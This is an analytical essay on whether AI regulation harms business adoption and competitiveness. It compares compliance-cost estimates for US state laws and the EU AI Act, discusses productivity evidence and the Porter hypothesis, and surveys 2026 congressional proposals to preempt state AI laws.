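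The EU's duties for general-purpose models also apply to smaller developers. Most providers must document their models, give information to firms that build on them, and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations must also test for serious risks and reduce them. Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that adapts somebody else's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training, which few employers will ever do.

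In testimony to Congress, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that tends to favour free markets, estimated that the New York law would require between 1,070 and 2,810 hours of work per company in the first year (*Gains, Frictions, and Skill Equalization*; Rinehart, 2025). He got this figure by asking language models to read the bill as if they were compliance officers. He did so in June 2025, before the governor's changes, so the figure is a rough guess about a text that never took effect.

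Still, the guess is useful, because it comes from an opponent of the law. At $200 an hour, the upper figure is $562,000. For a developer that only just reaches the $500 million threshold, that is

562,000 / 500,000,000 ≈ 0.11%

of annual revenue. If the developer passed the whole amount on to its customers, a $20 subscription would cost about two cents more. Even if the law also required $10 million a year of extra testing, the increase would be about 40 cents. It's hard to believe that many businesses would give up AI over that.

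A law regulating AI developers could affect adoption much more by delaying a model or keeping it off the market than by adding paperwork, and counting hours of paperwork doesn't capture that effect. SB 53 doesn't require developers to get permission before a release, but some proposals in Congress would let the government stop one. If the government blocked a new model for six months, businesses would keep using the previous one or buy from a competitor. During that time, they would miss any advantage the new model had over the one they used, which could be trivial for a firm that drafts leaflets and large for one that writes software.

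### Laws for firms that use AI

The same cost is a much heavier burden on an ordinary business. Rinehart used the same method on California's AB 1018, which did not pass and would have regulated automated decisions in matters such as hiring, and estimated that it would have cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over a decade, or $200,000 to $600,000 a year. This is about what the New York law would cost one of the world's largest AI developers, but AB 1018 would also have covered much smaller firms.

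Estimates of the cost of the AI Act's high-risk duties vary widely. In 2021 the European Commission expected compliance to cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system priced at €170,000, or about 4% of the price. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposal, put the cost at up to €400,000 for a small business with one such system. Most of the difference is the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch, which the Commission assumed many firms would not have to do. That duty applies to providers, so an employer that buys the software would pay for it only through the price.

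| Law or bill | Estimated cost | Size of firm | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, 2025 bill | $214,000 to $562,000 in the first year | $500 million in revenue | 0.04% to 0.11% |
| AB 1018 | $200,000 to $600,000 a year | $20 million in revenue | 1% to 3% |
| AI Act, the think tank's estimate | Up to €400,000 | €10 million in revenue | Up to 4% |

The $20 million firm is an illustration, and a firm that small might have less work to do than Rinehart's language models estimated. But errors of that kind could not close the gap between the first row and the others. The first two steps of the argument are therefore weak for laws that cover only the largest developers, and much stronger for laws that give small deployers their own paperwork. Evidence from medicine and New York City is consistent with this. Privacy laws seem to have slowed hospitals' purchases of electronic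 records, and at least one employer stopped using automated hiring tools for its New York jobs.

Rinehart also mentions that the expected annual cost to Colorado of its 2024 statute rose from nothing to between $2.5 million and $5 million, and that Connecticut's bill would have cost that state at least $3 million. These estimates of state spending are a fair criticism of the states' budgeting, but they don't show what any business would have paid.

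### How much productivity does a lost adopter cost?

There is good evidence that AI can make workers more productive, at least in some jobs. Rinehart describes a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,179 customer support agents who received an AI assistant at different times. With it, they resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled agents improved by about 34%, while the most experienced hardly changed. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang, 453 professionals did writing tasks, and those with ChatGPT finished about 40% faster and wrote better.

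In one trial, however, sixteen experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed afterwards that the tools had cut their time by 20%. The tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is out of date. But the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to be cautious about surveys in which managers report how much AI has helped.

To get from these results to a country's productivity, suppose that a rule reduces the share of firms using AI by 5 percentage points. Each of those firms would have used AI in a fifth of its work and gained 14% there. If they are of average size, national output is lower by

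0.05 × 0.20 × 14% = 0.14%.

That is a real loss, but it would be hard to detect among other influences on productivity. It would probably be smaller in practice, because a fixed cost mostly deters small firms.

If AI became much more useful, raising productivity by 50% in half of each firm's work, the same five points of adoption would be worth 1.25% of output. People who expect AI to transform the economy therefore have more reason to worry about lost adoption than people who see it as a writing aid. But they usually also expect AI to be more dangerous, which strengthens the case for some safety rules.

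Firms also have to reorganise to get the full benefit of AI. Rinehart describes a field experiment at the National Bank of Slovakia, where AI helped most with non-routine tasks but the employees who gained most were often in routine jobs. A simulation suggested that moving people between tasks would raise output by more than 7%. A country that made AI cheap but reorganisation expensive would miss much of this gain. This fits Cette and colleagues' finding that strict dismissal rules are associated with less AI use.

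A delay usually does less economic harm than a permanent loss. American factories began switching from steam to electricity in the 1890s, electricity overtook steam around 1920, and the change took about 20 more years to finish. Suppose AI raises productivity by a total of 10%, spread evenly over 20 years, and one country adopts it a year late. Throughout those years, the country is about 0.5% less productive than it would have been without the delay, and then it catches up.

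### Falling behind whom?

It is only partly true that a country's rules burden its own firms and spare their rivals, as the last step of the argument requires. The EU's duties for general-purpose models apply to anyone who sells in the EU, so American and Chinese developers must meet them there just as French ones must. A French developer probably sells a larger share of its output in Europe, though, and so bears proportionally more of the cost.

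Rules for deployers follow the firm's location more closely. A Danish manufacturer that uses hiring software will have to obey the AI Act, while a competitor in Texas won't. This is a disadvantage for an exporter with thin margins, though hiring software is a tiny part of its production costs. A Danish restaurant, by contrast, competes almost entirely with other restaurants under the same law.

Competitiveness also depends on rivals' rules. China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since 2023, a counterpoint to Hartley's warning that American rules will make AI tools harder to build while China develops more advanced technology. Within the EU, adoption ranges from 5% in Romania to 42% in Denmark under the same AI Act, so most of the differences between countries come from something other than the law.

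A race to build the most capable model differs from competition between exporters. If the leading models speed up research on the next ones, a developer that loses six months could fall further behind instead of catching up, and the calculation about electricity would not apply. The military version of the worry depends on this possibility, which is a reason to scrutinize any power to delay the largest developers. It has almost nothing to do with whether an employer must audit its hiring software, but Trump's order treats both kinds of rule as obstacles to winning the same race.

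### Can a rule pay for itself?

Some economists reject the assumption that safety rules are a net cost. Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, suggested in 1991 that strict environmental rules could make firms more competitive. He developed this idea, known as the Porter hypothesis, with Claas van der Linde in 1995. In their account, managers overlook savings because they have limited time and information. A limit on pollution makes managers examine their firm's waste, some of which turns out to be material the firm paid for and could have used.

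In 1997, Jaffe and Palmer divided the Porter hypothesis into three versions. In the weak version, rules lead firms to innovate, but the gains from innovation may not cover the cost of complying. In the strong version, the gains exceed that cost. In the narrow version, flexible rules that set a goal encourage more innovation than rules that prescribe a method.

For example, suppose an audit of hiring software costs an employer $10,000 and reveals that the software rejects good applicants whose CVs have an unusual layout. If fixing the fault saves $3,000 in recruitment costs, the weak version holds, but the employer is still $7,000 worse off. The strong version requires a saving of more than $10,000 and a reason why the employer hadn't checked the software voluntarily.

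Most tests come from environmental law, and they support the weak version best. Jaffe and Palmer found that American industries spent more on research after their pollution control costs rose, but didn't obtain noticeably more patents. In a 2011 study of about 4,200 factories in seven rich countries, Lanoie and colleagues found that stricter rules were associated with more environmental research, which was in turn associated with better business results. This gain was too small to offset the direct cost of the rules.

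Palmer, Oates and Portney objected in 1995 that if such savings were common, firms would find most of them without being forced. American firms estimated at the time that the savings were less than 2% of what they spent on pollution control. Later work gives Porter slightly more support. Albrizio, Kozluk and Zipperer reported in 2017 that after rules became stricter, productivity growth rose for a while in technologically advanced industries and firms but slowed in the least productive firms.

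The GDPR is the nearest equivalent in technology law. Firms exposed to it spent more on research, which fits the weak version. The strong version doesn't fit the findings that exposed technology firms earned less and that German firms shifted from inventing products to imitating them.

Nobody seems to have tested the Porter hypothesis on an AI safety law, and such a law may struggle to meet one of its conditions. Porter and van der Linde wanted rules that let firms choose their methods but leave as little uncertainty as possible. A pollution regulator can do both by setting a limit on emissions, measuring them at the chimney, and letting firms decide how to stay under it. Few of AI's risks can be measured that way, so a law that requires "adequate" safeguards is flexible but vague, while one that lists the exact tests is clear but gives firms no reason to invent better ones. Better measurements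 would ease this conflict, so research on testing may help competitiveness as much as lighter rules would.

### Is uncertainty worse than regulation?

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen accept that rules can be expensive, but say uncertainty is "far more disruptive to innovation than regulation itself". On this view, Trump's order, which was meant to help American companies, may instead harm them by leaving them unsure which state laws will survive.

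The evidence they describe doesn't quite establish that ranking. To do so, researchers would have to measure the effects of rules and of uncertainty on the same firms and the same outcome. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen instead compare two bodies of research, one with mixed results and one where nearly all the results are negative. But a consistent effect can be small. Suppose uncertainty cuts investment by 1% in each of ten industries, while regulation cuts it by 10% in five and raises it by 2% in the other five. The average effect of regulation is

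(5 × −10% + 5 × 2%) / 10 = −4%,

four times as large as that of uncertainty, even though its results are mixed.

None of the studies they describe measures how much AI businesses use. The studies cover approval times for medical devices, the path from nanomedicine research to products, research spending, patents, and firms' willingness to take risks. One is about uncertainty over monetary policy, not regulation. These outcomes matter more to a provider deciding whether to develop a product than to a firm that can cancel a subscription next month.

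Their criticism of the order is stronger than their general ranking. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states, and told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that have them. Until a court rules or a legislature gives in, a firm must prepare for a law that may not last. Colorado employers were in this position in April 2026, after the Justice Department joined the suit against the state's law.

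The order also told federal agencies to consider giving grants only to states that promise not to enforce such laws while the grant lasts. A firm in one of these states would face a law that is unenforced during the grant but enforceable again afterward, so the law would be a very poor guide for a ten-year investment.

### Both sides want clear rules

People who want to override state AI laws appeal to clarity, just as people who want more regulation do. Rinehart argues that a narrow federal law overriding the states would provide "the clarity and uniformity the economy needs". Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, who are far less hostile to regulation, also recommend stable national laws.

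But uniform rules are not necessarily clear. If ten states passed identical laws, each with a template and worked examples, a firm would know exactly what to do in all ten. If Congress then replaced those laws with a single duty to take reasonable care, the rule would still be the same everywhere, but every firm would have to guess what it required.

How much a patchwork costs depends on whether the rules conflict. If ten states each require a $10,000 audit, a firm that operates in all of them pays $10,000 if they accept the same audit and $100,000 if each requires its own format. Rinehart quotes Trump as saying that with 50 sets of laws, "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules". If so, a firm can comply everywhere by obeying the strictest state, and the complaint is about strictness, not the number of laws. The patchwork is a separate problem only where a firm can't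 satisfy the different definitions, formats or duties together. Hartley shows that states use different definitions, but not how often a firm has to do the same work twice.

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to bring order to this. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a June 2026 draft that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The draft's sponsors were Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, Roll Call, 2026).

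Obernolte introduced a fuller bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) quotes him promising "clear rules of the road" for developers. His co-sponsor Scott Franklin stressed that only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models would have to follow the rules.

In November, Obernolte's fellow Republican Celeste Maloy also promised developers "clear rules", but the bill she was promoting, the SAFE AI Act, would let states go further. Jacobs, one of two Democrats working with Maloy on the bill, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling". The three outlined it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

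A draft from Senate negotiators would go furthest on both strictness and uniformity. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft combines a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state AI laws. It would replace several fairly specific laws with one vague standard, unless the final text or a regulator defined what care means.

| Proposal | What it would require of developers | What it would do to state laws |
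|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Nothing yet, though it starts work on a national disclosure standard | Challenge "onerous" ones and ask Congress to override them |
| House draft, June 2026 | Address and disclose catastrophic risks | Bar laws on developing models for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Risk plans, independent audits and incident reports | Set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork |
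| Senate draft, September 2026 | Take due care, and accept that the government can block unsafe models | Override them |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Safety plans and incident reports, with fines and emergency powers | Keep them and allow stricter ones |

Since clarity alone gives no reason to prefer one of these over another, the choice depends on how much people think developers should have to do and whether they trust Congress or the states to decide that.

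### Where Congress stood in December 2026

None of the bills had become law by early December 2026. In mid-September, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that agreement was hard to reach and that Trump still opposed regulation. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks between Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were at a standstill. Cruz said a committee could take up a bill only after the election, in the last weeks of the old Congress.

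The Democrats then won both houses, which makes a broad override of state laws less likely. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, concludes that the result upended Republican plans for such an override. Two weeks after the vote, the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released only an outline and asked for comments before publishing the text. Any bill that passes will need Trump's signature, or enough votes to override a veto.

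Firms can expect more attention from Congress before it passes an AI law. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (WilmerHale, 2026), a law firm advises developers and deployers to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress and to check their exposure in states that have elected new attorneys general. It also advises them to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. That advice could discourage safety promises that might reassure customers.

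For most businesses, the scope of an override matters more than whether one passes. The June draft targeted laws on developing models, so it would probably have left Colorado's rules for employers largely in place. An override of all state AI laws would remove those rules, leaving the employer in Denver with general discrimination law and whatever the courts decide about Workday.
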